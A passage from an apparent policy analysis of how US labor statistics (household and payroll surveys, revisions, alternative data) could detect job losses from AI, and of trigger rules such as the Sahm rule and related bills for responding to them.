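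| Employment ratio | 0.25 points | 0.33 points | 0.38 points |
| Participation rate | 0.24 points | 0.32 points | 0.37 points |
| Unemployment rate | 0.21 points | 0.25 points | 0.27 points |

The household survey can usually detect a monthly change in employment only if it is at least about 650,000, though this threshold varies a little. The payroll survey can detect much smaller changes because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, its sample includes about 26 percent of all payroll jobs.

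Rainey attributed the lower unemployment rate to November's drop of 178,000 in the labor force. A change has to be about 673,000 to be statistically significant, so the labor force may not have shrunk at all.

A loss must be larger than the threshold for the survey to detect it reliably. If employment fell by exactly 683,000, the survey would be as likely to show a smaller drop as a larger one, and would miss the loss half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true loss must be about 1.5 times the threshold:

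683,000 × (1.64 + 0.84) ÷ 1.64 = 1.03 million

Here 1.64 is the number of standard errors a change needs to be significant, and 0.84 is the additional margin for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The smallest one-month job loss that the household survey would usually detect is therefore about one million, the loss used in the earlier examples. For the payroll survey, it is about 185,000.

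Gradual losses are harder to detect. Suppose 100,000 people lost their jobs to AI every month. After nine months, 900,000 fewer people would have work, which is still below the household survey's nine-month threshold. The payroll survey should show the losses sooner, but an analyst would have to know how many jobs employers would have added without AI.

Some changes pass the significance test by chance. The October table includes tests of 33 monthly changes, so about three should appear significant even if nothing has changed, and five did. One was the jump in involuntary part-time work, which was just over its threshold of 333,000 and reversed in November. Two others were a rise in unemployment among people without a high school diploma and a fall among those with only a diploma.

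The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for movements of at least 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate over three months. Between January 2022 and January 2026, it found only four episodes in which the three-month change was statistically significant, and each matched a lasting shift in the rate.

The employment ratio dipped in the summer of 2026 and then recovered. It rose by 0.44 points between July and October, more than the 0.33 required under the same approach, so the recovery was probably not just noise. But July was the lowest month of the year, and measuring from the lowest point makes any recovery look larger.

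### Young programmers and other small groups

The Bureau does not publish a threshold for young programmers, but its thresholds for other groups show how quickly precision disappears.

| Group | People, October 2026 | Smallest significant monthly change | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unemployed people | 7,068,000 | 369,000 | 5% |
| Unemployed for 27 weeks or more | 1,963,000 | 188,000 | 10% |
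| New entrants looking for a first job | 778,000 | 132,000 | 17% |
| Discouraged workers | 448,000 | 111,000 | 25% |
| Employed programmers in their early twenties | 200,000 (assumed) | about 67,000 | 33% |

The last row is an estimate. For small groups, the threshold grows roughly with the square root of the group's size, so it can be scaled from the figure for new entrants:

132,000 × √(200,000 ÷ 778,000) = 67,000

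A third of young programmers would have to lose their jobs in a month before the Current Population Survey showed a statistically significant change. According to the Bureau's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, so the survey would include only about 57 young programmers. The monthly threshold might be somewhat lower because people tend to stay in an occupation longer than they stay unemployed. That advantage disappears over six months, because by then the sample consists of entirely different households.

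Averaging a year of data helps less than twelve independent samples would, because the survey interviews the same household up to eight times. Twelve monthly samples contain only about 3.4 times as many different households as one. Averaging them would lower the smallest fall the survey can reliably detect to roughly a fifth of the group. In ADP's payroll records, young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 11 percent, and the household survey could not reliably detect a fall of that size among programmers alone. Researchers who use the survey therefore pool many occupations, which makes it harder to tell which ones are losing jobs.

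The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes standard errors for many small groups, but these are suited to comparing groups in the same month. It warns against using them to test changes over time, because interviewing the same people repeatedly makes one month's errors similar to the next month's.

### Falling response rates

Response rates for both surveys fell between 2015 and 2025, from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for the payroll survey. These figures come from *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

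The loss of precision so far is modest. The St. Louis Fed compared two months with similar unemployment and participation rates and found that a 6.3-point fall in the response rate raised the threshold for a detectable change in the unemployment rate from 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points. The household sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents is 61 percent larger. A net change of fewer than 50 answers can now move the unemployment rate by a tenth of a point. In April 2025 the Bureau relaxed its precision target, so the survey now has to be able to detect a monthly change in the unemployment rate of 0.3 points instead of 0.2.

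Bias could be a more serious problem than imprecision. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) cites research showing that people without jobs are more likely to be missing from later interviews. Suppose 59 percent of adults have jobs, and the response rate is 70 percent among them and 66 percent among everyone else. The survey would find an employment ratio of 60.4 percent. Weighting the answers by age, sex and race would remove some of this error.

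A constant error would not affect the trend, but if people who lost work to AI became less willing to answer the survey, even the employment ratio could hide part of the loss. The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none examined bias after 2021.

### The missing month

The household survey has no data for October 2025 because a 43-day government shutdown prevented the interviews. It had never missed a month before. The payroll survey does have a figure for that month, a loss of 140,000 jobs.

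The missing data for October 2025 also affects later comparisons. Analysts cannot calculate a yearly change in the unemployment rate for October 2026, and the Atlanta Fed's Wage Growth Tracker has the same problem. Analysts also had to compare November 2025 with September instead of October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics required a change of 0.26 percentage points between those two months to call it statistically significant.

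The household survey's response rate fell by almost 5 percentage points between September and November 2025. The Census Bureau had not sent its usual letters to households before the November interviews. November 2025 is therefore a weak baseline for yearly comparisons, though the unemployment rate has since fallen by half a point, well above the usual threshold of about 0.3 points for a statistically significant 12-month change.

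By February 2026 overall response had returned to its earlier downward trend, but Miller and Pitts found that households that had joined before the shutdown were answering more often than expected, which hid weak response among newer ones. Response among households that joined after the shutdown was below trend in 12 of 13 comparisons. The last households from before the shutdown leave the survey by January 2027, so overall response could fall again unless the newer ones respond more often.

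### Revisions to the job count

The first payroll estimate for a month comes out before many employers have answered. In 2024, responses covered an average of about 60 percent of the sample at the first release and 90 percent at the third, according to the GAO. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs for September 2026, raised it to 60,000 a month later and then cut it to 3,000. All three estimates are far below 122,000, the threshold for statistical significance, so none was large enough to establish that employment had grown.

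Once a year the Bureau also compares its job count with unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97 percent of jobs. The resulting benchmark revision lowered the estimate for March 2025 by 0.5 percent, or roughly 800,000 jobs. If that error had built up evenly over a year, it would have overstated job growth by about 66,000 a month. Payrolls grew by an average of 58,000 a month in the six months to November 2026, so a similar overcount would mean that they had actually fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) plans to publish the next final benchmark in February 2027.

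Part of the error comes from new firms, which the survey cannot add to its sample immediately. The Bureau estimates their jobs with a model that relies heavily on past patterns. If startups that use AI need fewer employees than earlier startups did, the model could overstate job growth until the next benchmark. Analysts would then see the loss of jobs about a year late, when the Bureau revises its estimates.

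### The dismissal of the commissioner

In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a report showed weak job growth and large downward revisions. He accused her of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that no evidence of manipulation has emerged since. The Bureau has continued to publish unwelcome numbers, including monthly job losses.

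Trump withdrew the nomination of E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the Bureau, and a longtime deputy ran it for most of the following year. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the Bureau since 2015. Hours before the confirmation, the Bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

The appointment reassured many economists but did not restore the agency's capacity. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026, after years of tight budgets and a wave of layoffs and resignations. The agency has reduced the sample for consumer prices, which analysts need to measure real pay, and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. The administration also abolished three committees that gave the statistical agencies outside advice.

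Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fears that a new job category that makes federal employees easier to fire could spread to the statistical agencies. Staff who produce unwelcome figures would then have reason to worry about their jobs, even if nobody asked them to change a number.

### What other sources add

The main alternatives to the monthly surveys are administrative records and private data. The table draws mostly on Beech's review of federal sources.

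| Source | Speed | What it covers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Former employees who file for benefits | Freelancers, new graduates and people who never file |
| Layoff notices | Before the layoff | Mass layoffs and closures at larger employers | Small firms, remote workers, contractors and hiring freezes |
| Job openings survey | Monthly | Openings, hires and departures by industry | Occupations |
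| Linked employer and worker records | 4 to 6 months | Each employee's earnings from job to job | Occupations, hours and contractors |
| Private payroll data | Monthly | Employees of the company's clients, often with job titles | Everyone else |
| Online vacancies | Daily | Jobs that employers advertise online | Jobs filled through contacts or promotion |
| Census Bureau survey of AI use | Every two weeks | Whether firms use AI | How they use it and what happens to their workers |

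The most quickly available data are often the hardest to interpret. One analysis in 2024 estimated that 18 to 22 percent of online job listings were "ghost jobs," which employers advertise but never intend to fill. If employers posted more of them while hiring less, vacancy counts would hide the weaker demand for workers. Layoff notices give early warning of a closure, but employers send them to state and local governments, which do not forward them to the federal government.

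Private payroll data come closest to combining speed with detail, but a payroll company's clients may differ from other employers. Researchers also need the company's permission to use the records. The linked government records cover far more workers, but in less detail.

### The missing link between AI use and jobs

Suppose an insurer starts using AI to assess claims in January 2027 and stops replacing adjusters who leave. It tells the Census Bureau that it uses AI. It lays nobody off, so there are no unemployment claims or layoff notices. The job openings survey may show slightly weaker hiring in insurance. By late summer, linked wage records for the first quarter show that the insurer has fewer employees, but not that those who left were adjusters or that the insurer had begun using AI.

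If the Census Bureau linked its survey answers to its wage records, researchers could compare staffing and pay, before and after adoption, at firms that adopted AI and similar firms that did not. But because the survey records only whether a firm uses AI, an insurer that automated its claims department would look the same as one whose marketing staff used a chatbot to write emails.

The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has asked for more detail, but its questions change from one edition to the next. In 2023 it asked whether technology had changed the number or skills of a firm's workers, without separating AI from other kinds of automation. Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems, but employees may not know which AI tools their employer uses, and neither would a graduate whom the firm never hired.

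Useful linked data would need to show when each firm began using AI for particular tasks, along with its workers' occupations, hours and pay, its output, and its use of contractors. Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, comparing them could not by itself prove causation.

### Attempts to collect better data

Several proposals would require employers to report AI's effects directly. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Labor Department on layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, as well as hiring and retraining (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*). Counting unfilled positions makes sense because most of the evidence for an effect concerns hiring. Sponsors introduced a House version in June 2026 (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to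 Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six federal bills on AI and work in the year to March 2026. The bills mainly proposed better data or more training.

States have moved faster. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that three states now require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. New York has added a question about automation to its layoff notices. In June 2026 its legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August the sponsors were still urging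 the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

Adding detail to state wage records may be a less conspicuous but more useful reform. Beech notes that a growing number of states ask employers to include job titles, hours and work locations in the records they already submit. Researchers could then see that the insurer had fewer adjusters or had cut their hours. If only some states collect these details, however, the records cannot show what is happening nationally.

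New questions in the household survey will take longer to add. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says a later redesign could help identify AI's effects, but its first priority is to let people answer online. It wants to run an online version alongside the existing survey for about 18 months, because people may answer questions about job search differently on a screen. Without that overlap, a change in the questionnaire could be mistaken for a change in unemployment. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, and officials told GAO that limited funding may delay it.

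Other countries offer partial models. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard shows that linking AI use to workers' records is technically possible, but it is a research project, not a regular statistic. In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that gives workers instructions or monitors them. It found that 90 percent of the American firms used at least one such tool. A measure that broad is of little use for identifying which firms are replacing workers with AI.

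### Objections to new reporting rules

Reporting takes time, especially for small firms without a personnel department. New York's bill exempts firms with 50 or fewer employees, but this would leave out small design studios and translation agencies that AI may affect early. More paperwork could also make employers less willing to answer voluntary surveys, whose response rates are already low. Joining records the government already holds would avoid most of this burden, and adding a job title to an existing wage report would take much less work than a new quarterly statement about AI.

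Linked records create a greater privacy risk. If a town's only insurer employs one actuary, a table of pay by employer and occupation would reveal that person's salary. Statistical agencies can restrict access and withhold figures for small groups, but withholding them removes some of the detail that makes the records useful. As the payroll survey's samples have shrunk, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has already stopped publishing employment in some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing, to meet its quality and confidentiality standards. Privacy concerns are also among the main reasons people refuse the household survey, according to the Bureau's *CPS Response Rates*.

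The most serious objection is that employers may not know, or may not say, whether AI caused a job to disappear. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Giella reports that, in the existing private count, employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The increase could reflect more displacement, more willingness to blame AI, or both. Even if the count is accurate, it averages about 13,000 announced cuts a month, compared with 5.2 million people who left or lost jobs in October.

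A legal duty to report would cover more firms than announcements do, but firms would still have an incentive to choose a convenient explanation. Unfilled positions would be especially difficult to report, because an employer would have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI. Layoff counts would also miss much of AI's effect if the largest change is in people's tasks, as experts suggest in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

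Employers can report what happened more reliably than why it happened. An insurer, for example, can state when it began using AI to assess claims, how many adjusters it employed before and after, and how many claims they handled. Researchers could then compare it with other insurers instead of relying on its explanation for any change in staffing.

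## Which indicators to monitor and when to act on them

Even without records that connect AI use to jobs, analysts can learn a lot by reading several indicators together, because layoffs, hiring freezes and pay cuts each move a different combination of figures. The table shows what to expect from each of five ways AI could reduce the demand for labor while businesses produce as much as before. The last two columns cover an ordinary recession and an aging population, which can have similar effects on the indicators.

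| Indicator | Layoffs, then search | Exit from the labor force | Hiring freeze for the young | Shorter hours | Lower pay, same jobs | Ordinary recession | Aging population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Up | Flat | Flat or slightly up | Flat | Flat | Up | Flat |
| Employment ratio, all adults | Down | Down | Slightly down | Flat | Flat | Down | Down |
| Employment ratio, ages 25 to 54 | Down | Down | Flat at first | Flat | Flat | Down | Flat |
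| Employment ratio, ages 20 to 24 | Down | Flat or down | Down | Flat | Flat | Down | Flat |
| Hours per adult, ages 25 to 54 | Down | Down | Flat at first | Down | Flat | Down | Flat |
| New unemployment insurance claims | Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Up | Flat |
| Hires | Flat or down | Flat | Down | Flat | Flat | Down | Flat |
| Employment Cost Index, after inflation | Flat or down | Flat | Flat | Flat | Down | Flat or down | Flat |
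| Labor share | Down | Down | Down | Down | Down | Often up at first | Flat |
| Gap between more and less exposed occupations | Wider in jobs | Wider in jobs | Wider in young people's jobs | Wider in hours | Wider in pay | Usually little change | Little change |

Layoffs due to AI and an ordinary recession differ clearly only in the last two rows. The labor share comes out quarterly and is subject to large revisions, so the gap between occupations is the better guide. Even that gap can mislead if a recession hits office work hardest, as higher interest rates may have done in 2022.

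Exit from the labor force and aging both lower the employment ratio for all adults, but only exit lowers the prime-age ratio.

Real data will show a mix of these patterns. The table leaves out average hourly earnings because a hiring freeze for juniors raises them and a pay freeze lowers them after inflation, so the two effects could cancel out.

### Ten figures to follow

Watching more series produces more false alarms by chance. The ten indicators below cover all five situations, and each comes with a second measure that helps show when it is misleading.

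| How often | Figure | Split by | Read it with | What the pair can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Employment ratio, ages 25 to 54 (three-month average) | Sex; degree or no degree | Unemployment rate for the same ages | If unemployment falls but the ratio does not rise, participation has fallen |
| Monthly | Employment ratio, ages 20 to 24 | Sex | School enrollment | Whether young people without jobs are studying |
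| Monthly | Hours per adult, ages 25 to 54 | Sex; degree or no degree | Prime-age employment ratio | If only hours fall, people are working shorter weeks |
| Monthly | Hires | Industry | New unemployment insurance claims | Few hires and few claims suggest a hiring freeze |
| Quarterly | Employment Cost Index, after inflation | Occupation group | Average hourly earnings | If average earnings rise faster than the index, low-paid jobs may be disappearing |
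| Quarterly | Labor share | Industry | Real hourly compensation | Whether pay is falling or only growing more slowly than output |
| Quarterly | Employment in more and less exposed occupations | Ages 22 to 25, 26 to 54, 55 and over | Total employment in the same occupations | Whether gains among older workers hide losses among young ones |
| Yearly | Detachment rate | Sex; degree or no degree | Prime-age employment ratio | Whether newcomers found work while displaced workers stayed out |
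| Yearly | Employment ratio, ages 55 to 64 | Sex; degree or no degree | New disability awards | Whether some of those who left work moved onto benefits |
| Yearly | Prime-age employment ratio, counting prisoners as jobless | Men, by race and education | Published prime-age ratio | Whether imprisonment is hiding joblessness |

The prime-age ratio comes first because it does not depend on whether people are looking for work. It can also change direction sooner than participation. Ajilore notes that after the Great Recession of 2007–09, the prime-age ratio began to recover several years before prime-age participation did.

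Splitting the figures by race is important because, according to Ajilore, employers are more likely to fire Black workers in a downturn and less likely to hire them until the economy is booming. In 2010, the unemployment rate was 16.5 percent for Black workers and 9.2 percent for white workers. The samples for each group are smaller, so a 12-month average is safer than a monthly figure, though it takes longer to show a change.

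The household survey is too small to compare workers in exposed occupations by age each quarter, so that comparison has to use private payroll records until the government's wage records include job titles.

None of the ten figures tracks displaced workers into their next job. The household survey partly does, through extra questions about job loss, which are asked every other January, according to Beech.

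The set leaves out several popular measures:

- U-6 mostly reflects a shortage of hours and barely responds when people leave work without searching.
- Overall participation falls as the population ages, and the January corrections distort it.
- Online vacancies include jobs that employers never intend to fill.
- Layoffs that employers blame on AI depend on what employers choose to say, and they exclude hiring freezes.
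- Data on chatbot use show where people use AI, not what happens to their jobs.

The monthly payroll count was the hardest to leave out because it is much more precise than the household survey. But it means little without an estimate of break-even job growth, so it is more useful as a check after another indicator suggests a problem.

Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias," the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. These ten figures have the same problem. For example, they include little about freelancers' earnings because no official source reports them quickly.

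### The Sahm rule

A trigger rule states in advance how far an indicator must move before the government responds. The best known is the work of the economist Claudia Sahm. Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a chapter published in 2019, proposed that the government automatically send people money when this condition holds:

average unemployment rate over three months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

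In April 2008 the three-month average unemployment rate was 5.0 percent, half a percentage point above its low of a year earlier, so the rule would have signaled a recession four months after it began. Across the six recessions between 1970 and the time of writing, the rule would have done so within three months on average. The federal program that extends unemployment benefits uses fixed levels, and national unemployment did not reach its 6.5 percent threshold until October 2008. Sahm prefers to use the change in the unemployment rate rather than a fixed level because the rate normal for a healthy economy shifts over time.

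The Sahm rule gap was 0.43 points in November 2025 and had narrowed to 0.27 by early 2026, according to Recession Dashboard's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. In November 2026 the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.1 percent, close to its low for the previous year, so the rule was far from triggering.

Sahm considers whether people who leave the labor force could distort the signal and answers that, at least at the start of recessions, the unemployment rate is "remarkably reliable." But that record comes from downturns in which many of those who lost work looked for new jobs. The number of job losses it takes to push the unemployment rate up to a given level depends on how many people search:

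job losses needed = (r × labor force − unemployed) ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

Here r is the unemployment rate that triggers a response and s is the share of job losers who search. With October's figures, a half-point rise puts r at 4.64 percent. Reaching that rate would take about 850,000 job losses if everyone who lost a job searched, 3.0 million if a quarter did, and 18 million if nobody did. A quarter is close to the long-run share in the studies of imports and robots.

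The losses must also come quickly to trigger the rule. If they are spread over several years, the low point that the rule uses for comparison rises along with the unemployment rate, and the gap between them may never reach half a percentage point.

### A matching rule for the prime-age ratio

The same design works for the prime-age employment ratio with the direction reversed:

highest three-month average in the previous 12 months − average over the past three months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

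About 84 percent of prime-age adults are in the labor force, so a half-point rise in their unemployment rate lowers their employment ratio by about 0.42 points if nobody leaves the labor force. Rounding the threshold up to a 0.5-point drop allows for a little more noise and makes the rule easier to remember. The rule fires when about 650,000 prime-age adults have lost work, or about a million people if the losses are spread evenly over workers of all ages. The Sahm rule fires first if more than about five in six of them look for work, and the prime-age rule fires first if fewer do.

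In 2020 the rule would have been triggered as soon as the April figure came out. Even if the ratio had stayed at January's 80.6 percent in February and March, April's 69.6 percent would have lowered the three-month average to 76.9 percent.

From June to August 2026, the ratio averaged 80.3 percent, about 0.4 points below its February level. That drop would not have met a threshold of 0.5 points, but it would have met one of 0.3 just before the ratio recovered. The lower threshold makes sense for anyone who thinks the dip deserved a response and is willing to accept more false alarms.

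A rule that covers only the past 12 months can miss a slow decline. If the ratio falls by 0.04 points every month, it is never more than 0.48 points below its level a year earlier, so the rule never fires, even though 3.1 million fewer prime-age adults have work after five years. A second rule could fire when the 12-month average falls at least 0.75 points below its highest level in the past five years. It would detect this decline after 25 months.

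The prime-age rule would also miss a hiring freeze that affected only people in their early twenties. A separate rule for ages 20 to 24 would need a threshold of about 1.25 points to allow for the smaller sample. Even that rule would have missed the decline Atkinson and Yamco found in exposed jobs held by young people, which equaled 0.9 percent of workers that age over almost three years. Only a comparison between occupations can detect a loss that small.

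Both rules need to account for corrections to the data and missing months. The January 2026 correction lowered the employment ratio for all adults by 0.47 points, so it would have come close to triggering a half-point rule based on that ratio, even though the drop didn't reflect any job losses. Legislators could require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to remove the effect of such corrections before the rules are applied. They should also specify what happens if a month's data are missing, as they were for October 2025.

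### False alarms and missed alarms

Sahm found one false alarm in the earlier postwar data, in 1959, but a recession followed six months later. The rule was triggered again in July 2024, based on the figures available at the time, and no recession followed. This was probably partly because immigration had enlarged the labor force, so unemployment could rise without a wave of layoffs. AEI criticized several bills that would have triggered large anti-recession benefits immediately under those conditions.

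The prime-age rule would almost certainly not have been triggered that year. The ratio stayed between 80.4 and 80.9 percent from August 2024 to February 2025, so its average could have fallen by half a point only if the ratio had spent three months at 80.9 percent and then three at 80.4 percent.

How many false alarms to accept depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, C is the cost of responding to a false one and H is the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, responding makes sense when

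p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose paying benefits unnecessarily would waste $5 billion, while failing to pay them in a real slump would do $20 billion of harm. The government should then pay them if the chance of a slump is above 20 percent. Waiting until it is 95 percent certain would make sense only if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed slump.

Steps that cost little money can start at a lower threshold. When the government sent out payments in 2008, the tax agency estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems after Congress settled the details. Preparing those systems early costs little, even if nobody uses them. Sahm also describes a compromise in which Congress agrees on the details in advance and the trigger starts a vote instead of a payment.

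When either rule fires, a few quick checks can catch many false alarms. Analysts can check whether the payroll survey, which has a separate sample, also shows weaker employment, and whether the change appears among both men and women and in more than one industry. If the drop appears in only one survey and one small group, that is a reason to wait another month.

The rules also need to specify when support ends. In early 2013, a temporary payroll tax cut expired while the unemployment rate was still 2.7 percentage points above its level before the recession. Sahm's plan would have continued payments in a severe recession until unemployment was within 2 points of its level at the first payment. For a lasting loss of work, a prime-age rule could continue support until the ratio had regained most of what it lost. If the ratio never recovered that much, Congress would have to decide whether to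 make the support permanent.

### Dashboards and monitoring proposals

Existing dashboards each cover a different part of the problem. The Yale Budget Lab tracks the mix of occupations, which would show mass displacement but not the loss of a few hundred thousand entry-level jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators draw on payroll research that can detect such a loss, though only among one company's clients. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story."

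Anthropic also proposes a small government unit that would follow AI through the economy sector by sector, test whether institutions such as unemployment insurance could cope with a shock, and flag early signals that should trigger a response. It compares this unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created for the transition after the Second World War. The Labor Department's planned research hub would do some of this work, but its published description covers only regular analysis and doesn't mention any power to trigger a response.

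*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* comes closest to a monitoring system based on the prime-age employment ratio. It proposes an index that adds up unemployment, underemployment and lost wages. The index uses the prime-age ratio instead of the official unemployment rate because people may stop looking for work, and the official rate would then not count them. That choice is sensible, but adding the parts together is risky. If a million people lost their jobs while pay rose for everyone else, the higher pay could offset the job losses in the index. Publishing the parts separately would avoid this.

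The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill in Congress, would require better tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor and better forecasts for occupations, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Employers would have to estimate the percentage of their layoffs that is due to AI, according to a summary on Congress.wiki. Those percentages would look precise but would be based on guesses. The bill also proposes survey questions about how workplaces use AI (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), which would be more useful.

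### Plans that tie money to an indicator

Several proposals would change taxes or benefits when an indicator crosses a threshold. The table shows how many people, in millions, would have to lose their jobs to reach each threshold, starting from October 2026. It assumes that those who do not look for new work never count as discouraged workers and, in the last row, that the losses are spread evenly over all ages.

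| Trigger | If everyone searches | If a quarter search | If nobody searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule: unemployment rises half a point | 0.9 | 3.0 | 18.4 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act: U-4 above 5 percent | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.8 |
| Schatz's planned bill: unemployment above 5.5 percent | 2.3 | 8.0 | 42.2 |
| Anthropic's second tier: unemployment of about 10 percent | 10.0 | 30.8 | 100.0 |
| Prime-age ratio falls half a point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

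The last column is an extreme case, but the middle one is plausible if AI has effects like those of imports and robots. In that case, it would take about three times as many job losses to set off an unemployment trigger as its designers might expect.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs in areas such as housing and child care. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of the tokens (small units of text) its models read and write and 3 percent of its AI sales. Both rates would rise once U-4, which was 4.4 percent in October, exceeded 5 percent.

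Although U-4 includes discouraged workers, it would hardly change if people left work and didn't look for another job. The bill would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects, including lower pay and shorter hours, which the tax trigger would miss.

Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would trigger an automatic government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, as Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reports. Officials in charge of grants, loans and regulation would then have to prioritize employment. Two quarters is a long time to wait for income support, but it is reasonable for a response this broad because it rules out most false alarms.

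Anthropic's framework has three tiers, at unemployment rates of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks. The first includes measures that Anthropic considers sensible in any case, such as insurance that tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paying job. The second adds longer unemployment benefits and payments to people who have used up their benefits and to new entrants who have searched without success. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and regularly measured. It also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share, but the framework gives no thresholds for these. In its description of the third tier, some people eventually stop searching for work, which would lower the unemployment rate that is supposed to trigger the response.

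Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend," a direct payment to Americans that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers" (Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026)). Particle.news' *New York Candidate Unveils 'AI Dividend' Tied to Measured Job Loss* lists three possible triggers: a lasting drop in labor force participation, squeezed wages in sectors exposed to AI, or productivity gains without matching job growth.

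These triggers cover more of the five situations than an unemployment rate does, but they need tighter definitions. Aging alone would eventually cause a lasting drop in overall participation. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the latest year while private jobs grew only 0.7 percent, so the last trigger might already be met at an unemployment rate of 4 percent.

Other plans don't specify a threshold. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI exceeds "defined thresholds," but gives none. Third Way, a think tank, wants unemployment benefits to expand automatically when layoffs spike, which would not happen if employers froze hiring instead of laying people off. OpenAI is also funding work by the Progressive Policy Institute on "livelihood insurance" that would pay out after broad changes in an occupation.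 That could help people whose pay or hours fall, but for most occupations the official data are too slow or too noisy to determine when to pay out.

### Whether to wait for proof that AI is the cause

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock. A laid-off claims adjuster has the same rent to pay whether the employer was responding to AI, high interest rates or a lost contract. If Congress strengthened unemployment insurance and AI turned out to matter little, the improvements would still help in the next recession.

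Proof can also take too long. Chinese imports grew rapidly from the 1990s to 2007, but *The China Syndrome* was not published until 2013. By then many displaced workers had been out of work for years.

Job losses caused by AI may be hardest to separate from those caused by a recession when the most people need help. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses related to automation happen in the first year of recessions. If firms wait for a recession to replace people with AI, both will have caused the same layoff, and an official who has to choose one cause may refuse help to someone who qualifies.

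Trade Adjustment Assistance was weak because it helped only workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* says OpenAI's suggestion of temporary help for "industry-specific displacement" could have the same weakness.

However, Equitable Growth points out that ordinary unemployment insurance excludes almost all entry-level workers, including new graduates, because they lack the required earnings history. The evidence of an AI effect is also strongest for this group. Acting regardless of whether AI is the cause would therefore help them only if Congress also changed who can claim, for example by paying benefits to people who have searched for a first job for several months.

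There are good reasons to wait for evidence about the cause before taking some other measures. Anthropic notes that temporary support suits a temporary shock, while a lasting fall in demand for labor requires permanent changes, and that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse. A tax credit for firms that keep their staff can save jobs through a short slump, but over many years it could keep unproductive firms in business. GovAI describes a similar tradeoff: overreacting wastes resources, and underpreparing leaves workers without support.

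Attributing job losses to AI matters even more for a tax on AI. Casar says the tax "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss" (TaxProf Blog), but its rate depends on U-4, which rises in any recession. If a banking crisis pushed U-4 to 7 percent, AI companies would pay a higher rate for job losses they had not caused. Serena Booth of Brown University, quoted in Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), argues that the tax will raise little revenue if fears of mass job loss are wrong. That is doubtful, because companies would pay the starting rates even at low unemployment, and AI could sell very well without replacing many people. Supporters may still think AI companies should help pay for public jobs in a recession because they can afford to, but that argument doesn't depend on AI having caused the losses.

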